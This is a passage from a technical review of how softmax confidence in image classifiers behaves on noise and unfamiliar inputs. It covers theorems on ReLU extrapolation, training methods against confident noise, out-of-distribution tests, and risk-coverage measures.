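The theorem's only condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. The limit then holds for almost every x; the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. That can happen in a region where all the units of one layer are off, because the logits, and therefore the MCP, are constant there.

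A toy network with two classes shows that the MCP need not rise steadily toward this limit. At distance t along a ray, two hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, t − 2). The logit of class A is h₁ and the logit of class B is 1.5h₂.

| Distance t | Logit of A | Logit of B | Predicted class | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A | 0.88 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | tie | 0.50 |
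| 10 | 10 | 12 | B | 0.88 |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | B | 0.999 |

Beyond t = 2, both units are on and the logit of B rises by 0.5 relative to the logit of A for each unit of distance. If the training data ended at t = 2, confidence would seem to fall with distance from the data in a test at t = 6 but to rise in a test at t = 20. The theorem guarantees only that confidence eventually rises, and doesn't give the distance at which the rise begins.

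### Why no fixed temperature prevents it

Temperature scaling divides the slopes by the temperature T but leaves their order unchanged. In the toy network, a temperature of 10 lowers the MCP at t = 20 from 0.999 to 0.67, but the MCP reaches 0.999 again at t = 146. A higher temperature moves the problem further out, and no finite temperature removes it. Hein and colleagues note that a rejection threshold fails for the same reason, and conclude that fixing the problem requires changing the architecture.

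*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to inputs in which a single feature grows, such as one measurement in a patient's record. It also covered other measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the probabilities and the disagreement among several networks. Under a mild condition on V, each measure settles at a fixed value as the feature grows, so it stops changing with distance. For several networks together, that fixed value can still indicate uncertainty. If three of five networks become certain of class A and two become certain of class B, their average gives A a probability of only 0.6.

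Radial basis function networks have the opposite limit. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the N training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from every centre, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are close to one another. Hein and colleagues made this exact. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. No two logits at x can then differ by more than A·exp(−γr²). From this it follows that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

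r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)].

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 when the input is at least 2.64 units from every training point. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that their radial basis function network made no confident errors on noise.

A ReLU network can also supply a score that falls far from the training data, if the score does not come from the softmax. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to treatment, restates and relies on a theorem that, under mild conditions, a probability density over the network's features falls to zero along almost every ray.

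### Normalisation and an extra class

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proved that the MCP can tend to 1 along a ray only if the top logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. They point out that layer normalisation prevents this growth. It rescales the signals within a layer separately for each input, which limits the size of the signals that later layers receive. Batch normalisation does not prevent the growth, because it takes its scale from the training data, so a distant input can still produce very large signals.

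Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied fully connected networks of infinite width trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit away from the data for some training sets. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a finite bound across all inputs. In experiments with one-dimensional data and layers of 128 ReLU units, the networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line, while those with it soon levelled off.

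These results concern limits, and a network can still be highly confident when the top logit's lead over the others is bounded. If that lead can never exceed 9.02, a ten-class network may still give every distant input an MCP of 0.999. Layer normalisation prevents the MCP from approaching 1 in the limit, but it still allows the 91 percent confidence seen in the 2016 experiment.

Rashid and colleagues therefore add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the network's features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. If all the features become ten times as large, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra one about a hundredfold. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, they proved that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray.

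### From the limit to the 91 percent

The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as they acknowledge, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Other kinds of data have no such bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to medical predictions in which time is one of the inputs, and reports that predictions already reach their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed data.

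The Gaussian noise used in 2016 has values outside the valid pixel range, but as a vector it is only about three times as long as a digit image. Whether a factor of three is enough to produce near-total confidence depends on the network. Hein and colleagues had to scale uniform noise by a median factor of only 1.5 to reach 99.9 percent confidence on their own MNIST network, so a small factor can be enough. In the 2016 network, a factor of three was not enough for all of the noise, some of which still scored far lower.

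The 2016 network, however, used GELU units, and the theorem covers only piecewise linear ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that results on how ReLU networks extrapolate do not automatically carry over to smooth units. They trained a network with 64 GELU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and its output grew in nearly straight lines on both sides of that range, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. A single GELU grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, but the network had units with positive input weights and units with negative ones, so some grew on each side. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive and the output levelled off on the left.

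These networks predict a number instead of a class, but a short calculation gives the same result for logits. A GELU's output differs from a ReLU's by at most 0.17 for any input. When an image is multiplied by α, the biases and the differences between GELUs and ReLUs therefore contribute only a bounded amount to each logit, however large α is. Each logit of a GELU network is thus α times a slope plus a bounded remainder, and the slope is the same as in a ReLU network with the same weights. If one class has the largest slope, its lead over the others grows without limit as α increases, and the MCP tends to 1.

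The finite size of the noise is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem than the choice of unit. The noise is only three times the length of a digit, so the bounded remainders may still matter. The slopes also depend on the trained weights. The theorem makes high confidence on the noise unsurprising, but it does not predict the figure of 91 percent.

Length alone also doesn't explain the ranking. If it decided the MCP, the noise images would have scored higher than the digits because they were longer, but they scored lower.

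### Why unfamiliar inputs can lower the MCP

Pearce and colleagues set out to explain why the MCP detects unfamiliar images as well as it does. Their account starts from the last hidden layer, whose outputs form a feature vector z. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class i is the product of z with the class's weight vector w_i, which one can write as

w_i·z = ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. The length ‖z‖ shows how strongly the network responds to the input, and the largest cosine shows how closely the combination of features matches that of a known class. Shortening z has the same effect as raising the temperature, so it always lowers the MCP.

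The effect of the angle depends on how the network arranges its classes. Pearce and colleagues considered equally common classes whose average feature vectors have a fixed length. They proved that a cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights is then lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and are spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The features of each class form a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector. In this arrangement, turning z away from the nearest weight vector lowers the MCP. They proved this for two and three classes, and approximately for many classes.

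With other arrangements of the weight vectors, the MCP can rise as the largest cosine falls. Suppose three classes have weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points along the third and has an MCP of 0.665. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44) reduces the largest cosine to about 0.9 but raises the MCP to 0.70, because the first class's logit falls by 0.44, while the second's rises by only 0.1 and the third's falls by only 0.1.

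Trained networks come fairly close to the even arrangement, although related classes such as breeds of dog share some features. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the final weights of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three digit classes. Accuracy was about 99.5 percent each time. Only the even arrangement and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

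Researchers now call this arrangement neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that its full form requires training well beyond zero training error, but that the trend appears earlier and in many kinds of network. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theory has confirmed that it is a minimum of the cross-entropy under mild conditions. However, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty pulling each class's features together made OOD detection worse. The even arrangement widens the region in which an unfamiliar input would get a low MCP, but it does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs fall there.

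For that, Pearce and colleagues rely on a second tendency, which they call filtering. A deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks some of these or combines them oddly, so its feature vector tends to be shorter, or to point between the classes. Their simplified model of the MCP puts both effects into one formula:

MCP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp[−c‖z‖(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)]),

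where θ is the smallest angle to any weight vector and c is the common length of the weight vectors.

With ten classes, c‖z‖ = 8 and a perfect match, the MCP is 0.999. Halving the length of z reduces it only to 0.90, halving the cosine instead reduces it to 0.94, and halving both reduces it to 0.56. Filtering can therefore work as described and still leave noise with an MCP of about 0.90, because the exponential turns even half of a large lead over the other logits into a high probability. This MCP is high but still lower than that of most digits, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found.

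### Tests of the filtering account

Pearce and colleagues tested filtering on noise by training a convolutional network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. They drew 2^27 (about 134 million) of the 2^81 possible images at random and picked out the five that the network classified most confidently as each digit. These images were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digit the network had assigned.

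The result indicates that, among random images, the network is most confident on those that happen to resemble digits. Its confidence on the rest may also have been high, since the paper does not report the average MCP for the sample. The same images could have been selected even if the average were 91 percent. High confidence also does not guarantee that an image resembles a digit, because the static images evolved by Nguyen and colleagues reached at least 99.99 percent confidence without looking like digits.

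In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found broader evidence that networks respond more weakly to unfamiliar inputs. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so with ten equally common classes the MCP would fall towards 0.1.

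They traced this to the later layers, where the signals from unfamiliar inputs became smaller, so the biases determined the output. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs had this effect in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither. Their theory, for a simplified ReLU network with two classes, suggests that training tends to leave each layer of a deep, wide network responsive to little more than one direction. An input whose signal has little component in that direction at even one layer would then produce a small output.

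There were exceptions. Digits that the researchers had altered to cause mistakes produced larger signals than ordinary digits. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring reduced the signals, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, increased them. The network also estimated higher ages for the noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles. Noise can therefore strengthen a network's response if it resembles a feature the network has learned to detect.

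### Where detection fails

Even if filtering is common, detection with the MCP is far from perfect, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Besides the MCP, they tested the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, and a density estimate, which measures how common an input's final features are among the training images without using the softmax.

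They attributed density's AUROC gain over entropy to the softmax. This gain includes the effects of both extrapolation, where unfamiliar inputs fall in regions of high confidence, and ambiguous training images, whose low MCP is justified. They attributed the remaining shortfall from 100 percent AUROC to overlapping features, where the network maps an unfamiliar image to much the same features as a training image. In one example, a network trained on classes that included ankle boots consistently classified handwritten digits as boots.

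| Training images | AUROC of the MCP (%) | Points lost to softmax extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.7 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The paper prints the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7, which must be a misprint for 10.7. Its density score was 89.3 percent, 10.7 points short of 100, and the mean of 7.4 is also correct only if the overlap is 10.7. The losses are measured from the AUROC of entropy, which was on average 0.7 points higher than that of the MCP.

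On average, overlapping features accounted for more lost points than softmax extrapolation, a result Pearce and colleagues stress because it contradicts a common view of the softmax. But on the two simplest datasets, MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, softmax extrapolation accounted for about six times as many lost points as overlap. The method also attributes any weakness of the density estimate to overlap, which may overstate overlap's share. None of the unfamiliar inputs was random noise.

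In a second test, Pearce and colleagues took EfficientNetB1, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and adapted it to five smaller tasks. The MCP reached an average AUROC of 99.0 percent, and the density score reached about 100 percent. They conclude that training on broad data gives a network more varied features, so fewer unfamiliar inputs produce features similar to those of familiar ones.

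### Two meanings of "far"

Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts comes from their different uses of "far". Hein and colleagues mean inputs with large values, while Pearce and colleagues mean inputs from an unfamiliar collection of images with ordinary pixel values. Pearce and colleagues accept that scaling up an input scales up its features and raises the MCP. They object that two-dimensional diagrams make scaling look like the typical way to leave the training data, when an unfamiliar photograph usually has no greater magnitude than a familiar one. The theory of Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited magnitude, so it does not contradict the theorem.

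Rocha and colleagues also regard growth and reversion to a constant as results for different settings, partly because softmax outputs cannot grow without limit. This reason is not enough for the MCP, because the logits can still grow and drive one probability towards 1, as the theorem describes, while all the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The two cases differ in the size of the input and the network's response to its pattern.

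Critics of the softmax often take the theorem as a sign that confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images is meaningless, while Pearce and colleagues hold that training makes it informative. The theorem does not apply to images of normal size, so it cannot settle this disagreement. The AUROCs in the table support Pearce and colleagues on ranking, but Pearce and colleagues make no claim about calibration, so their paper gives no reason to read an MCP of 91 percent on an unfamiliar image as a 91 percent chance of being right.

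The Gaussian noise of 2016 is far from the training data in both length, which raises the MCP, and pattern, which lowers it. The average scores allow a rough estimate of the two effects. The noise is three times as long as a digit but has a lead of only 4.5, compared with 8.4 for digits, so the network responded to it less than a fifth as strongly per unit of length. If the logits grew in proportion to the input, the same noise at the length of a digit would have a lead of about 1.5 and an MCP of about 0.33. Biases and the wide spread of scores make these numbers uncertain, but shrinking the noise and running the classifier again would test the estimate.

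## Later experiments with noise, and training against it

The Gaussian noise images used in 2016 had about three times the norm of a digit image and many pixel values outside the valid range, so their size alone might explain the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues tested noise that stays within that range. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel uniformly at random. They then blurred each image, which turns the speckle into soft patches, and stretched its range of pixel values to offset the contrast lost to blurring.

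They gave this noise to LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, and to residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The last column below gives the share of noise images that pass a threshold set to let through 95 percent of the test images.

| Training images | Mean MCP on test images (%) | Mean MCP on smoothed noise (%) | AUROC (%) | Noise accepted (%) |
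|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 72.0 | 94.3 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 67.2 | 92.8 |

The MNIST network gave this noise about half the confidence that the 2016 network gave Gaussian noise, and the MCP separated the noise from digits almost perfectly. The CIFAR-10 network did much worse. Its average MCP was higher on noise than on any of the study's four sets of unfamiliar photographs, where the averages ranged from 73.8 to 80.0 percent. The CIFAR-100 network had a lower MCP on noise but an even worse AUROC, because its MCP on its own test images was also low.

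### Searching for confident noise

These averages are for random noise. Hein and colleagues also adjusted each noise image to raise its MCP. At each of 200 steps, they made the small pixel change that would raise the top probability fastest, keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value. Each of the four networks gave the adjusted images an average MCP of 100.0 percent, and no AUROC was above 3.5 percent. On MNIST, a digit had a higher MCP than an adjusted noise image only about three times in a hundred.

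Like the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, the adjusted images did not visibly resemble digits. The MNIST network's confidence on the original noise averaged only 46 percent, but changing each pixel by at most 0.3 could produce images that it classified with high confidence. A scanner is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but a person trying to fool the classifier could.

Hein and colleagues used a much cruder search in their scaling test. They multiplied all the pixels of a uniform noise image by a growing factor, as in their theorem about rays, and recorded the smallest factor at which the MCP reached 99.9 percent. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

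Most of these scaled images have pixel values above 1, so the researchers also clipped them to the valid range, setting every value above 1 to exactly 1, and ran the networks again. The MCP was still above 95 percent for 98.7 percent of the images on MNIST and for at least 99.8 percent on the other three collections. Clipping changes a third of the pixels at a factor of 1.5 and 96 percent at 28.1, which leaves an almost white image with scattered darker dots. These are valid images, so the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, does not explain the networks' confidence in them. But the researchers chose the factor separately for each image, so the percentages are not for noise of one fixed brightness.

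### How 46 percent and 91 percent fit together

Hein and colleagues' MNIST network had an average MCP of 46 percent on smoothed noise, but its MCP reached 99.9 percent on half of the uniform noise images when they were scaled by 1.5 or less. Uniform noise of this size has a length of about 16, or about 24 after scaling by 1.5. The Gaussian noise used in 2016 had a length of 28, which a valid image can reach only if every pixel is full ink. A network can therefore have a low MCP on soft, moderate noise and a very high one on harsh, bright noise. The 46 percent average does not show that the earlier 91 percent was a mistake, because the two figures come from different inputs.

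The comparison does not separate several possible causes, because the 2016 network was fully connected while LeNet is convolutional, and the two kinds of noise differ in range, brightness and smoothness. Rashid and colleagues partly separated these causes by testing the same networks on both unblurred uniform noise and smoothed noise. They trained each network five times in the ordinary way and measured how much of the noise was accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of test images.

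| Training images | Uniform noise accepted (%) | Smoothed noise accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 ± 7.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 ± 2.8 | 25.6 ± 1.4 |
| SVHN | 33.5 ± 3.9 | 14.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 ± 15.5 | 40.4 ± 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.6 ± 3.3 | 72.7 ± 1.3 |

Uniform noise was harder to reject than smoothed noise for all five collections. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that blurring weakened the signals inside a face-reading network, while scattered extreme pixels strengthened them. Hein and colleagues therefore probably got a low figure on MNIST partly because their noise was smooth.

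The training images matter at least as much. Rashid and colleagues used LeNet for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images have the same size and format, but the Fashion-MNIST classifiers accepted 92 percent of the uniform noise, while the MNIST classifiers accepted 14 percent. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, which has to be lower when a network is less confident about its test images.

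Results on noise can also vary between training runs. The figures after ± must be standard errors, because the paper elsewhere reports 20.0 ± 20.0, which is exactly what five runs give if one accepts every image and four accept none. For CIFAR-10 and uniform noise, the standard error of 15.5 implies a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points between runs. For example, four networks that accepted 92 percent of the noise and one that accepted 15 percent would give almost the same mean and error. The same five networks accepted 58.8 ± 0.6 percent of photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard deviation of little more than one point. Networks that accept nearly the same share of unfamiliar photographs can therefore accept very different shares of noise. The three MNIST networks of Hendrycks and Gimpel agreed closely on Gaussian noise, but a single figure for another classifier is less reliable.

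### Training on rubbish

If ordinary training produces high confidence on noise because its loss has no term for noise, adding such a term should remove that confidence. The idea of training a digit reader on things that are not digits dates from the early 1990s, when engineers were building systems to read whole ZIP codes. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, described a system that cut an image into small cells and joined neighbouring cells into candidate digits. For one image of "35133", it formed eleven candidates, at least six of which had to be wrong. They found that making each candidate's scores add up to one, as the softmax does, discarded information about whether the cut was good, so they scaled the scores over all readings of the whole image instead. Bromley and Denker (1993) proposed the more direct remedy named in their title, *Improving Rejection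 Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

Hein and colleagues tried the remedy with artificial noise. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with smoothed noise and minimises

average of −ln p(y|x) over training images + λ × average of ln MCP(z) over noise images z,

where y is the correct label of x and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight of the new term. The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second is lowest when all K classes are equally probable, where it equals −ln K, or −2.30 for ten classes. At an MCP of 0.91 it is −0.09, so a network can lower its loss considerably by spreading its probability on noise.

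Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies the same penalty to the worst case near each noise image. It replaces ln MCP(z) with

max ln MCP(u), over all images u whose pixels differ from those of z by at most 0.3.

Before each weight update, ACET searches for this maximum with 40 gradient steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel the full 0.3. These extra steps make ACET much slower than CEDA. The table gives the mean MCP in percent after ordinary training and after each method.

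| Network and images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: smoothed noise | 46.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| MNIST: adjusted noise | 100.0 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| MNIST: clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 65.4 | 37.3 | 23.9 |
| MNIST: handwritten letters | 82.1 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10: smoothed noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10: adjusted noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
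| CIFAR-10: photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10: photographs of classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

CEDA and ACET both lowered the MCP on smoothed noise to 10 percent, the minimum for ten classes, with an AUROC of 100 percent. Test error changed little. On CIFAR-10 it was 8.87 percent with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44 percent with ACET. On MNIST it rose from 0.51 percent to 0.74 percent with CEDA and 0.66 percent with ACET, or 23 and 15 more errors among 10,000 digits.

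The result is evidence about what caused the 2016 finding. The networks kept their architecture and softmax, so neither makes high confidence on valid noise unavoidable. The softmax has no output for "none of these", but it can give every class the same probability, and the networks learned to do so once the loss favored it.

The networks often learned something narrow. The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so the perfect scores on it are unsurprising. After CEDA training, a small adjustment of the pixels brought the CIFAR-10 network's confidence back up to 98.5 percent. ACET withstood the adjustment, even with 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training, but a different kind of search might still find confident images nearby.

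Some of the benefit carried over to real images. After ordinary training, the MNIST network gave one greyscale photograph an MCP of 99.60 percent. After ACET, its highest MCP on any of the greyscale photographs was 40.41 percent, although it had trained on none of them. On handwritten letters, the AUROC rose only from 88.3 to 91.2 percent. Hein and colleagues point out that some of the network's confidence on letters is justified, since a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1.

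ACET raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on smoothed noise from 82.7 to 100 percent, but its AUROC fell from 85.6 to 85.2 percent on CIFAR-100 photographs and from 87.2 to 85.8 percent on photographs of classrooms. It rose on house numbers, perhaps because many of those images are blurry and have large areas of similar colour, which makes them more like the training noise.

ACET did not remove the problem far from the data either:

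| Scaling of uniform noise | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor to reach 99.9% MCP, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor to reach 99.9% MCP, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images above 95% MCP, ordinary training (%) | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Clipped images above 95% MCP, ACET (%) | 0.0 | 50.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

For MNIST, the required factor became too large to have practical meaning. For CIFAR-100, the factor did not change, but no image kept a high MCP after clipping. Training can therefore remove most of the confidence on valid noise, but the architecture still leads to high confidence on large enough inputs.

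### A separate detector for abnormal images

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used distorted images to train a second score, leaving the MCP unchanged. They added a decoder to the digit classifier to reconstruct the input image from the classifier's internal features, and trained the two together on digits. They then froze this network and trained a few more layers, the abnormality module, to distinguish normal digits from digits that were blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise. The module uses the class probabilities and the squared differences between the image and its reconstruction to produce a single number for how normal the image is.

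| Images compared with digits | AUROC of the MCP (%) | AUROC of the module (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88 | 100 |
| Uniform noise | 99 | 100 |
| notMNIST letters | 87 | 100 |
| Omniglot characters | 95 | 100 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 98 | 100 |

The rise from 88 to 100 percent on Gaussian noise is the least informative result, because the module was trained on digits with Gaussian noise added. The letters are better evidence, because the module was not trained on any, and blurring or rotating a digit does not turn it into printed type. Both columns come from the same network, so the gain shows that the network's features and reconstructions contained information about unfamiliar images that was missing from the MCP. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the reconstruction and how much from the distorted training examples.

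### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the training. Their network, PreLoad, has an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and the logit for that class is a weighted sum of squared features.

They proved that in any network with this extra class, the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 1 along a ray. That would still allow a limit of 0.999, so the stronger result for ReLU networks is more useful. In those networks, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray.

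The theorem guarantees that the extra class eventually overtakes the others, but not where this happens relative to the images a user will encounter. Suppose a network that satisfies the theorem has one feature, g, and its logits are 3g for class A, 0 for class B and 0.1g² for the extra class. At g = 2, class A has a probability of 0.99. At g = 15, its logit is 45 against 22.5 for the extra class, so its probability is practically 1. The extra class overtakes it only when g exceeds 30.

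In a test with uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4 percent of the images for all five training collections, and PreLoad accepted none. This protection came from PreLoad's squared features and not just from its extra class, since an extra class with an ordinary logit was unreliable. On MNIST, the ordinary logit version rejected all of this noise but accepted 99.9 percent of images that lay 10,000 units away in a random direction. On CIFAR-10, its acceptance rate was 20.0 ± 20.0 percent, so one of the five networks failed completely.

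PreLoad also rejected all the valid uniform and smoothed noise on MNIST. Its extra class was trained on 300,000 real images, so it didn't need examples of noise. But the digit classifier with PreLoad still accepted 29.7 percent of handwritten letters, compared with 32.1 percent for an ordinary network. Its AUROC on the letters was 89.0 percent, slightly below the ordinary network's 90.2 percent.

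A method that rejects distant noise can still accept nearby noise. Rashid and colleagues also tested a density estimate fitted to the features of an ordinary network. It rejected all the distant noise on MNIST but accepted 81.3 percent of valid uniform noise and 97.5 percent of smoothed noise.

### Noise as a unit test

Programmers use unit tests to check that a small piece of software handles simple cases correctly. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) applied the idea to OOD detection with 17 kinds of synthetic image, including noise and plain black, white or grey. Each test has 400 images. They suggest that a detector should fail a test if it accepts more than 10 percent of the images at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. They report the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs, because a good average over both could hide a complete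 failure on black images.

Their classifiers sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Many existing sets of supposedly unfamiliar photographs turned out to contain objects from these classes, so they also assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs from 64 other classes, and checked by eye that none contained an object from the original 1,000.

The MCP did well on noise. In the main results, which cover a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, it accepted at most 2.2 percent of the noise images and no plain black, white or grey ones. But with one version of ConvNeXt, it accepted 60.5 percent of the images in a test with a regular pattern. On the NINCO photographs, the MCP of networks of the same types accepted between 47 and 65 percent, so testing only on noise would have made detection seem nearly solved when it was not.

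CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class, showed the same contrast. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured its confidence by the largest softmax value over these comparisons, a measure similar to the MCP. CLIP did well on the synthetic tests, but its two versions accepted 67 and 80 percent of the NINCO photographs.

Other scores failed in the opposite way. On a ConvNeXt with extra training data, virtual-logit matching (ViM), which combines the logits with information from the last hidden layer, accepted 41.5 percent of NINCO photographs, compared with 47.2 percent for the MCP. But with this type of network, ViM accepted every black, white and grey image in the synthetic tests. ViM and two other scores based on the same layer each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 models.

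A failed noise test reveals a specific defect, which is that the system gives confident answers to noise. This matters in practice because a covered lens or broken sensor can produce a black or noisy image. A failed test can also refute a general claim, as when the 2016 experiment showed that the MCP is not the probability of a correct answer on every input. Passing is much weaker evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar objects, because noise lacks the outlines, textures and parts that a photograph of such an object may share with a training class. Even the best detector in the study, a vision transformer with a score based on distance between features, accepted 98 percent of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which look much like the sea lions in ImageNet.

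Newer evaluations can include noise that has been added to photographs. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses NINCO and other collections of photographs as unfamiliar inputs. It also uses ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. The object in such an image is often still recognisable, so a method that rejected every noisy image would also reject some that the classifier could label correctly.

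## How well it catches a classifier's own mistakes

The MCP has performed best at detecting misclassified ordinary images, which most systems encounter far more often than pure noise. In the 2016 experiments, its AUROC for error detection was between 87 and 97 percent. Researchers have since compared it with many scores that are more elaborate, and few have beaten it consistently.

### The risk-coverage curve

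The AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but the number of mistakes that reach a user also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The risk-coverage curve reflects both. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold drops the least confident answers, which lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers risk.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. On a finite test set, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out, coverage rises one answer at a time, starting with the most confident. The AURC is then the average of the error rates along the way. Take again the three right answers with MCPs of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 and the two wrong ones with 0.80 and 0.60:

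| Lowest MCP kept | That answer | Coverage (%) | Error rate among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60 | 0.333 |
| 0.70 | right | 80 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100 | 0.400 |

The average of the last column, 0.197, is the AURC. A perfect ranking, with both wrong answers at the bottom, would give 0.130, and random rankings would average 0.400, the classifier's overall error rate. The excess AURC is the actual AURC minus the perfect one, here 0.067.

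A more accurate classifier can have a better AURC despite ranking its predictions worse. For example, a second classifier might make only one mistake in five predictions and give that mistake the third-highest MCP. Its AUROC would be 50 percent, no better than guessing, compared with 83 percent for the first classifier. But its AURC would be 0.157, which is better than the first classifier's 0.197. Its excess AURC would be 0.117, which is worse than the first classifier's.

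Researchers disagree about which measure to use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the AURC because many methods alter the classifier as well as the score. A method that makes the classifier worse may raise the AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) prefers the AUROC because a group of networks can have a lower AURC than a single network merely by being more accurate. The AURC is suitable for choosing between whole systems, while the AUROC or excess AURC is suitable for choosing a score for an existing classifier.

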